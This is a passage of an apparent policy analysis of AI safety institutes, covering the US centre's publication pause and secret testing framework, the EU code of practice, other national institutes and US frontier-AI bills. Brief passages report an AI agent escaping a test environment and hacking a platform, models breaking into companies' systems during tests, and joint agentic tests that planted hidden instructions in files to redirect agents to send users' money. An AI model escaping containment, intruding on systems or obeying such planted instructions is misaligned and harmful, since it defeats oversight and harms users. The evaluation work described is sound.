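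The same sources described a dispute over responsibilities. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing, and the Journal considered the order a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Security was the stated reason, but rivalry between departments may have made the instruction broader than security required.

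Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and sent Lutnick a copy (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential and that foreign adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. He asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

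Budd's letter is useful evidence because he supported the president's policy. He valued publication for the sake of American competitiveness, while a safety campaigner would want the same reports as a check on developers. In this limited sense, the centre's findings had become useful to people with different aims, and the pause took some of those findings away.

Despite the pause, NIST has since June listed items on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, joint work with the UK institute, guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people perform a task, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. By contrast, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) states that the centre has stopped publishing research. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the restriction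 falls mainly on reviews of American models.

An exception for Chinese models can be defended on security grounds. Anyone can already download GLM-5.2 and look for weaknesses, so an attacker would learn little from a report on it, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might reveal something new. But the exception also means that the public keeps reading about the faults of Chinese products and learns less about those of American ones, which makes the centre's work look more partisan than it may be.

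The hacking alarm is the most likely cause of the pause, and the struggle inside the administration probably contributed. The centre had published freely for a year under its 2025 name, and it released its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro only a month before the order.

### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework on 3 August, just after the 60-day deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the framework would measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had reported that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents came too late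 to have prompted the framework, but they drew wider interest to its contents.

The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests. Sam Altman had visited the week before to discuss the tests and OpenAI's next models. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the framework was still not public.

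Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the national cyber director's office declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. The group therefore could not learn through its lawsuit what developers could learn about the tests by accepting an invitation.

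The NSA, meanwhile, wanted a larger role. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part in the programme, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has refused. The British arrangements have the same problem.

In October the Federation of American Scientists criticised the framework's design more than its secrecy. The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. The framework also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model could be very valuable to a company. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because they already have secure facilities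 and don't depend on developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for partners, and cleared agencies would still make the final decisions.

This would add time and cost, as the federation admits. But it would keep the sensitive details secret while giving someone other than the NSA a reason to look for errors. It would also return a small part of the work to NIST.

### The September pledge and the third name

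On 29 September technology executives met Trump at a White House summit. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that they signed a separate accord that day. The pledge was voluntary, like the commitments that seven companies had made to the Biden White House in 2023. Its timing suggests that it was part of the response to the summer's incidents, and its voluntary form fits an administration that preferred companies' promises to regulation. At the summit, as during the drafting of the June order, company leaders dealt directly with the White House.

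Trump's order of the same day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), gave the centre its third name and changed its acronym from CAISI to CAISSI. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. By the next afternoon, NIST had edited the topic page now called *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017).

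The order gives "Super Intelligence" the definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. A program that ranks loan applications therefore officially counts as super intelligence. The centre's six tasks also stayed the same, except that their wording now uses the new term and refers to NIST's other staff more simply.

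Outside the federal government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Many in the catastrophic-risk coalition want to prevent or delay such a system, and Senator Bernie Sanders used the word in this sense when he called for a ban in early December. A testing body could help the coalitions by giving them precise shared terms, but the centre now has to apply one of the field's most contested words to AI systems of every kind, including chatbots, spam filters and software for ranking loans.

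Few others have adopted the term "Super Intelligence". Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would keep using it too. Even federal agencies have been inconsistent. Giella found that the State Department described one initiative as its main effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times later on the same page.

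The second renaming reflected President Trump's own preference, and he has called the new term "much more accurate". The first renaming did not lead to the second, because the order applied to every agency at once. Rapid progress in AI gave Trump a justification, but alarm over hacking is unlikely to explain the choice of a more flattering word.

### Who the centre answers to

The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department, but control over it has moved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan from October to transfer three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him.

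That puts the invitation in about April 2026, the month Mythos appeared. It also helps explain why Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross in June about an office under Lutnick. PBS News' version of the Associated Press story, *AP sources* (2026), reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office.

The move was part of a wider concentration of AI policy around the president. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the new body was created the week after Trump met with company leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs it and also coordinates AI policy across government.

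A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. The alarm over hacking made such failures more serious, since a delay of a few weeks could let a dangerous model reach the public before anyone in government had acted on a test. The administration's habit of running policy from the White House also contributed. By contrast, Lutnick promised in 2025 that the centre would continue to operate within NIST and work with other agencies from there.

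### Secrecy and closeness to power

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing a cyber evaluation before anyone has fixed the weaknesses it reveals can help attackers. Classified tests can also draw on unpublished flaws, which no public benchmark could include. Developers may share more about an unfinished product if they trust officials to keep the details private.

This justifies hiding test questions, attack methods and unrepaired flaws, but it is a much weaker reason to hide overall results or the programme's rules. Sanders, the CNAS researcher, notes that evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results, including those on cyber risks. He accepts that a classified threshold gives officials more freedom to adjust which models they cover, but the public then has to trust them to use it properly.

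The week the Journal reported the pause, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Customers could now use the model, but the American centre could not publish an assessment of it. The UK institute had already published results for Mythos in April and May, so attackers knew roughly what it could do. Delaying publication until a developer has released a model and repaired its worst flaws would provide most of the protection needed.

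Moving the centre closer to the White House has advantages. A test result is useful only if someone acts on it, and Kratsios and Cairncross can reach the president, the NSA and the Treasury more easily than the acting director of a small office in NIST. Agencies that would ignore a request from the Commerce Department might also cooperate with the centre.

The disadvantage is that the White House has political interests in the companies whose models the centre tests. Caleb Withers of CNAS points out that developers will keep the government's "carrots and sticks" in mind even when a framework is voluntary, citing Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. If an office that answered to the White House issued a harsh finding about Anthropic, outsiders would have trouble telling whether it reflected the model or the administration's quarrel with the company. A mild finding about a company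 with better connections would raise the same doubt. Remler adds that allies may be less willing to adopt American technology if an intelligence agency decides which models are dangerous.

Publication is the best protection against such suspicions, so the two policies do more damage together than either would alone. Outsiders could still trust an office close to the president if they could check its work, and they could place some trust in a secretive office that was independent of politicians. The UK institute has belonged to a unit around the prime minister since July 2026, but it still published its Zero Energy results in December.

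## Institutes in other countries and their international network

Britain and the United States both rely on voluntary cooperation, so comparing their institutes cannot show whether legal powers help an institute mediate. The European Union, by contrast, gave its AI Office a law to enforce. Canada's institute funds research into a wider range of harms, and Singapore's works closely with companies that build or use AI. All three belong to an international network of ten members, which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

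### Eight designs

| Body | Host | Legal powers | Remit over present harms | Formal seats for outside groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Yes, through fundamental rights | Working groups for the code of practice; advisory forum under the AI Act |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Yes, its evaluation guide covers fairness and privacy | Working groups, mainly for companies |
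| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | None | Partly, including privacy and fraud | None known; companies can join a related foundation |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None, though the AI Basic Act provides for it | Limited | Consortium of companies, universities and research bodies |
| Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | Yes, through research funding | Academics help to steer its research; none known for campaign groups |
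| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | None | Yes, including bias | Partner universities and organisations |
| France: National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | None of its own | Limited | None known; its members are public bodies |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | A group of Chinese research institutions | None | Not clearly defined | Its member institutions |

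Most of the seats in the last column belong to companies, universities or public bodies. Only the European Union has given campaign groups a formal place, though developers had better access there.

China does not belong to the international network, but Chinese researchers work with foreign ones. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and from SaferAI, a French safety group. They compared 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Developers and safety researchers could evidently work on the same document despite political divisions between their countries. No trade union or human-rights group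 contributed.

### The AI Office and its powers

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the Act defines broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights. A model falls into this most advanced category by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

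These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents and test a model, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But the Act contains little detail about how a developer should meet its duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added general-purpose models late in their negotiations and left the provisions vague. They expected a code of practice to supply the specifics, so the AI Office had to organise the kind of negotiation that the British and American institutes never held.

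### How the code took shape

The EU AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and also held a public consultation, which had drawn nearly 430 submissions by the time work on the code of practice began, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Almost 1,000 people attended the first plenary, held online on 30 September. The European Commission says they came from model developers, companies that build on those models, civil society and universities.

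Participants divided into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and risk management within companies. Independent experts appointed by the Office chaired the groups and wrote the drafts. Yoshua Bengio, a leading member of the catastrophic-risk coalition, chaired the group on technical measures and so had a direct part in writing rules for developers.

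The experts published a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 14 November 2024. The working groups discussed it the following week, and participants sent written comments. The second draft, published on 19 December, included changes based on that feedback (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). A third draft appeared in March 2025, with comments due by the end of that month. The Commission published the final code on 10 July, about two months later than planned.

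In each drafting round, developers also had separate workshops where they could talk directly to the chairs. The European Commission justified this by pointing out that the code was mainly addressed to developers. The AI Act supports that view, since it gives developers the leading role in drafting and other groups a supporting one. For the third round, the chairs also planned to invite civil-society organisations and companies that use the models.

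As the drafting neared its end, critics including Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the arrangement unfairly gave several leading American developers privileged access and too much influence over the text. Unions and campaigners had made a similar complaint before Bletchley, but these critics had been able to read and respond to three drafts.

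### Objections from both sides

Civil-society groups also objected to the text, particularly to its treatment of discrimination. Earlier drafts had listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most advanced models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, left the process that month because it thought the draft did too little to protect access to reliable information.

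An argument for the change is that systemic risks are supposed to come from the special capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas a fairly simple program can discriminate against job applicants. Other parts of the AI Act regulate AI in hiring and credit. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, which made it harder to tell campaigners that protection would come from elsewhere.

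The final code requires developers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. The present-harm coalition therefore got more than the third draft had offered, but not an explicit duty to test for discrimination.

Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path (Kroet, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It criticised the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also noted that no Chinese company had signed.

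About 26 companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta could therefore reject the code but would still have to comply with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

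The companies that signed the code also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had recommended the code to developers as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). Campaign groups also took part in designing the code but have no seat on the taskforce. They can seek a seat on the Act's advisory forum, which covers the whole law and has no special role in applying the code.

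### Canada's wider research programme

The Canadian government launched its institute in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. It supports academic research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and work on government priorities through the National Research Council. In 2025 CIFAR announced two research networks under the programme, one to help courts deal with AI-generated evidence and the other to reduce models' bias against speakers of non-standard dialects.

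The British institute has never awarded a grant explicitly for a project like the second of these. Neither project needs access to an unreleased model, so the Canadians could start without a frontier developer's permission, but no developer has to use the results. The researchers also answer to a funder, not to the defendants or dialect speakers the work is supposed to help.

India's institute has a similarly broad remit. It operates as a hub for universities and other partners, and the government mission behind it has funded work on bias in healthcare. India is not a member of the international network, although the members planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026.

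Canada has had a modest part in the network's joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in them. Canadian staff translated questions into Cantonese and Farsi, checked the models' answers and wrote up the results for those languages. They also helped analyse the cyber tests, but the published reports do not record them running a model in any of the exercises. Despite its wide remit, Canada did not have much control over what the network tested.

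In July 2026 the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about why and how they test, while withholding dangerous material such as data on biological weapons or methods of getting past safeguards. Such a rule could help both civil-rights groups and safety campaigners see which harms an evaluator had left out.

### Singapore's work with companies

Singapore's institute belongs to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University and works with IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) reports that the Singaporean, British and American institutes have built partnerships with leading developers to get access to their models.

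Singapore also works with companies that use AI models. IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation, whose members include Google, IBM and Microsoft, to develop tools for testing AI. In 2025 the foundation and IMDA ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Such a test might show that a hospital's summary tool leaves out something a doctor needs.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Singaporean paper on testing whole AI systems. It advises evaluators to identify the risks of a particular use, build a realistic test environment and examine both the result and how the system reached it. This advice partly answers the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism of model testing.

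Singapore's approach has extended to present harms such as discrimination. In late 2024 IMDA and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, asked people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four models, including ones from Anthropic and Meta. The developers took part voluntarily.

These projects show that testing done closely with industry can cover more than weapons and cyberattacks. However, IMDA and its partners chose the topics, and companies decided whether to take part. An employee or patient who suspected that a system had treated them unfairly could not have required anyone to test it. Singapore has been more successful at connecting developers with business users than at connecting either group with its critics.

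### The network's joint tests

The network grew out of a statement that governments made in Seoul in May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work in its mission statement: research, testing, shared guidance, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. It has published three joint tests.

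| Date | What members tested | Leaders | US role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks | US, UK and Singapore | Joint leader; ran a test in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages; cyber skills | Singapore and Japan; UK for cyber | Comments on the cyber analysis |
| July 2025 | AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks | Singapore; UK for cyber | None |

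The second exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get around safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts on the models. Another model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

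Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though results stayed within about 10–15% of those in English. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model might warn the user about a harmful request and then supply part of the instructions anyway. These findings matter to consumers as well as security agencies, because Kiswahili speakers should get the same protection as English speakers.

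For the third exercise, members gave AI agents simulated tools and observed how they used them. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In the first, the user openly asked for something harmful. In the second, the request was innocent, but a file that the agent opened contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. In the third, the request was innocent but so vague that the agent could cause harm by accident. For example, an agent told to post some messages passed if it noticed that one contained a password and left it out.

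Two other models graded the agents. They disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader, and usually did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on automated grading would therefore get its least reliable results for people developers already serve poorly.

Kenya, the only African member, wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, covering dangers such as phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform, supplied the guide for reviewers and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. They call Kenya's position a "control gap", since more resources on the same terms would not let it decide what to test. Canada, a rich country, had a similar position, so money alone does not explain the division of work. The reports do not show whether either country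 wanted a larger role.

None of these tests had discrimination as a main subject. Civil-society groups had no documented part in designing them, although privacy and fraud are consumer issues.

### What members share

In the mission statement, members agreed to share research and the results of their domestic tests only "as appropriate", which leaves each government to decide what to share. The joint tests used models already on the market, which avoided the most sensitive material, and some of the published results are anonymous. Vij and colleagues, for example, name the two models they tested but do not reveal which one did worse.

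After a meeting in December 2025, the network's members said it was still an open question what evaluators should share. They agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, but worried that sharing too much detail could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability (UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*).

Membership has not guaranteed access to models either. Britain coordinates the network, yet an American request interrupted its early access. Washington later reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A smaller member such as Kenya could hardly rely on the network to obtain an unreleased American model.

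### Who dropped "safety", and why

The members confirmed their new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in San Diego in early December 2025, when Britain also became coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, had seen a draft document that attributed the change to a "re-focus" of priorities. Neither account identifies the member that proposed the name or mentions American pressure.

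There are still reasons to suspect such pressure. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their institutes. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) noted that staff of the American institute had not been invited to that February's summit in Paris. The United States then took no part in the third joint test. Members who wanted to keep the United States involved had a reason to choose a name it could accept.

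Sources disagree on how far the United States had withdrawn from the network. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the country had abandoned joint testing and left the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued membership among the safety policies the Trump administration kept. Absence from one exercise is weak evidence that the United States had withdrawn completely, particularly as the network had published no later exercise by October 2026. The United States was still a member in July 2026, when the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which builds on a NIST document.

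ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three priorities from the network's launch: the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment. NIST announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content at the same event. None of the network's later joint tests was about synthetic content, and its 2026 guidance covers how to conduct evaluations. The American centre's task list had omitted synthetic content since June 2025.

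Synthetic content therefore faded from the network's published work before the network changed its name, a shift that suited Washington. This is consistent with a concession, but no published document records one. The members went ahead with work on fraud and data leaks when the Americans were absent, which suggests that they did not choose every subject to please Washington. They also had a scientific reason to concentrate on measurement, since their automated graders' results had so often differed from people's judgments.

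The network kept some of its social concerns. After the San Diego meeting, members still agreed that evaluations should account for different languages and cultures, and civil-society organisations joined industry leaders at the July 2026 meeting in Seoul. These organisations had no standing seats, though, and the network's guidance covers how to test well but does not address which harms should be tested for.

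### Powers, remit and seats

Legal powers seem to matter most in getting developers to negotiate seriously. European companies and their American rivals spent nine months on the EU's code of practice because they would have to comply with the AI Act either way. They then accepted a detailed public text, whereas the terms of most British and American agreements remain private. The size of the European market also helped, since developers might prefer to withhold their products from a small country with the same law.

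Legal powers did not ensure that every coalition got what it wanted. The law gave developers the leading role, they had their own workshops, and discrimination was removed from the mandatory risks. For the coalition focused on present harms, remit mattered more than powers. Because the AI Act covers fundamental rights, campaigners could argue that leaving them out would misread the law, and the final code kept a duty to consider them. They could not make that argument about the American guidance on misuse, which had excluded discrimination before anyone commented.

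The Canadian and Singaporean institutes have broad remits but no powers. Canada's has produced useful research and Singapore's has produced useful tests, but neither has had to settle a dispute between a developer and its critics. Formal membership had the least effect on its own. The American consortium admitted civil-rights groups as members and then removed fairness from its agreement. The European working groups had more effect because participants were arguing over a draft that would soon have legal significance.

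This ranking relies heavily on one case, because the European Union is the only network member whose testing body enforces a law on frontier models. By December 2026, the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to tell whether companies will keep cooperating once it starts using them.

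## Whether the institutes brought the coalitions closer

By the end of 2026 several organisations were asking governments for things they had not asked for three years earlier. OpenAI wanted Congress to make testing by the US institute compulsory, and consumer groups were warning senators about existential risk. To credit an institute with such a change, we need to know what the organisation wanted before, what contact with the institute or finding by it came in between, and why another cause doesn't explain the change better. Many other things could also have caused these changes, including a change of government in both countries, new state laws and a run of alarming incidents.

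### The campaign to put the US institute into law

In 2024 technology companies and safety campaigners lobbied Congress together for the US institute. In April more than 80 organisations signed a letter asking for full funding of NIST's AI work. Its five organisers were Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the software trade association BSA, the Center for AI Safety, the consumer group Public Knowledge and the Federation of American Scientists (2024). If Public Knowledge counts as part of the present-harm coalition, all three coalitions had a member among the organisers.

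ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies, led a second letter on 21 October. ITI and ARI (2024) asked congressional leaders to authorise the institute by law before the end of the year. The table sorts the letter's 66 signatories by main activity.

| Type of signatory | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 38 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Lockheed Martin |
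| Trade associations | 7 | ITI, BSA, National Retail Federation |
| Catastrophic-risk groups | 8 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Center for AI Policy, FAR AI |
| Present-harm groups | 2 | Public Knowledge, Thorn |
| Universities, think tanks and others | 11 | Carnegie Mellon, Federation of American Scientists |

A few of these signatories could be classified differently. ARI and the youth group Encode Justice, both counted with the catastrophic-risk groups, also campaign on present harms. Thorn, which fights the sexual abuse of children, also builds software. But no trade union or civil-rights organisation signed. Several of these organisations belonged to the institute's consortium at the time, but it is not known whether anyone asked them to sign.

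The signatories wanted an institute with enough money to do research and to test models before release. They argued that other countries might write the rules for AI if there were no such institute. They did not say whether a developer would have to submit a model, what should happen if a model did badly in a test, or whether the institute should look at discrimination.

Those omissions let both sides of a recent dispute agree that a government laboratory should test models, without giving up anything they had been fighting over. Three weeks before the letter, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice had sponsored the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. All five signed the October letter.

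Signing also did not require a change of mind. Meta had resisted British testing that spring, arguing that an American company should follow American rules, and supporting an American institute was consistent with that argument. The safety groups had wanted government scrutiny of advanced models since 2023. The joint support of Meta and the safety groups is good evidence of acceptance, the second of the four tests, but it is not a change of position.

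### How the bills failed and came back

Committees in both chambers had already approved bills to authorise the institute. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the House version. Maria Cantwell and Todd Young wrote the Senate version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, which nine senators sponsored, four of them Republicans. The first part of the Senate bill dealt with voluntary standards and testing tools, so developers could still have refused to take part if the law the campaigners wanted had passed.

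Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, still saw the bill as an extension of President Biden's approach to regulation. According to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), he proposed an amendment to replace it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar. No other senator supported the amendment, but he and a few other Republicans kept the bill out of must-pass legislation. After the November elections, Senate Republicans withdrew from the wider talks on AI.

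On 18 December Cantwell formally reported the bill to the full Senate. The same day Congress passed the annual defence bill, whose AI provisions dealt with the military's own use of AI. They were the first AI provisions of that Congress and probably the only ones, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024).

The campaign failed because the political parties disagreed over Biden's legacy, not because developers and safety groups disagreed with each other. Young told Axios that he would try again and was "happy to call it something else". Six months later, Howard Lutnick renamed the institute without legislation.

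DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included a version of the bill in a much larger draft in June 2026. The draft would have given the centre a basis in law and a director chosen by the commerce secretary. The centre had had broad support for two years, including Obernolte's, but it was left out when the two introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act in July. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a new under secretary of commerce would have the job instead, and that CAISI does not appear in the bill.

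### Britain's missing AI bill

The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Both the catastrophic-risk coalition and much of the present-harm coalition had wanted some kind of legislation. In 2025 ministers promised a consultation on such a law and a statutory footing for the UK institute, but by April 2026 they preferred to rely on existing regulators.

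The British government changed its position, moving towards what most developers preferred. Ministers could point to the institute's dozens of voluntary tests when asked why Britain needed a law, but nobody has produced evidence that this led them to delay one. The government's wish for growth and good relations with Washington would explain the delay equally well. The delay also left the institute without a statutory footing.

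If the institute had been brokering a settlement, we might expect a draft that campaigners and developers had argued over, or a public record of what each would accept. The European code of practice produced both. In Britain, the promised consultation would have been the obvious place to negotiate, and the institute, with more than 100 technical staff, could have supplied evidence to everyone involved.

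### OpenAI asks for a stronger US institute

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The company called on Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior official. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

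The company attached major conditions. The centre could recommend changes to a model but not approve or block it. If the centre missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that the deadline would make the requirement only as strong as the centre's capacity. The centre has only $10 million a year, so a developer could satisfy the law by waiting for an overworked evaluator to run out of time. The think tank also doubted the plan to certify private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers and government staff might assess them faster and more independently.

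OpenAI's acceptance of compulsory evaluation in 2026 is the change of position that an institute most plausibly helped to bring about. Its 2024 agreement with the US institute had been voluntary. The company cited its pre-release testing with CAISI and its partnership with the UK institute as work that a federal law could build on. After two years of such testing, it knew roughly what an evaluation would require of it and that the testers could be useful.

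But OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A licensing authority can refuse permission, which CAISI could not do under OpenAI's plan. The company was therefore more willing to accept compulsion than it had been in 2024, but less willing to accept a veto than in 2023.

State laws also gave OpenAI a strong reason to want a federal law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), warned of a "patchwork" that would confuse consumers and take developers' resources away from safety. He wanted federal experts to handle the most technical reviews. OpenAI already knew and trusted CAISI, but much of the pressure to choose a federal body came from the states.

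Some people in the catastrophic-risk coalition liked the plan. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers a new policy blueprint*, said the plan "exceeds expectations a lot", though the details would matter. The two coalitions had come closer on whether government should test models before release, but they had not agreed on what should happen after a bad result.

A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress leaked in October and showed how much disagreement remained. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) thought the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder. Many safety advocates also criticised it, even though Anthropic had worked with both institutes for two years and its employees share more of these advocates' beliefs than employees of most companies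 do.

### Three proposals in December 2026

By early December Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
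|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| What developers must meet | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
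| Stage | Updated summary in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft on 2 December |

Trahan's bill had the broadest support in its original form. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

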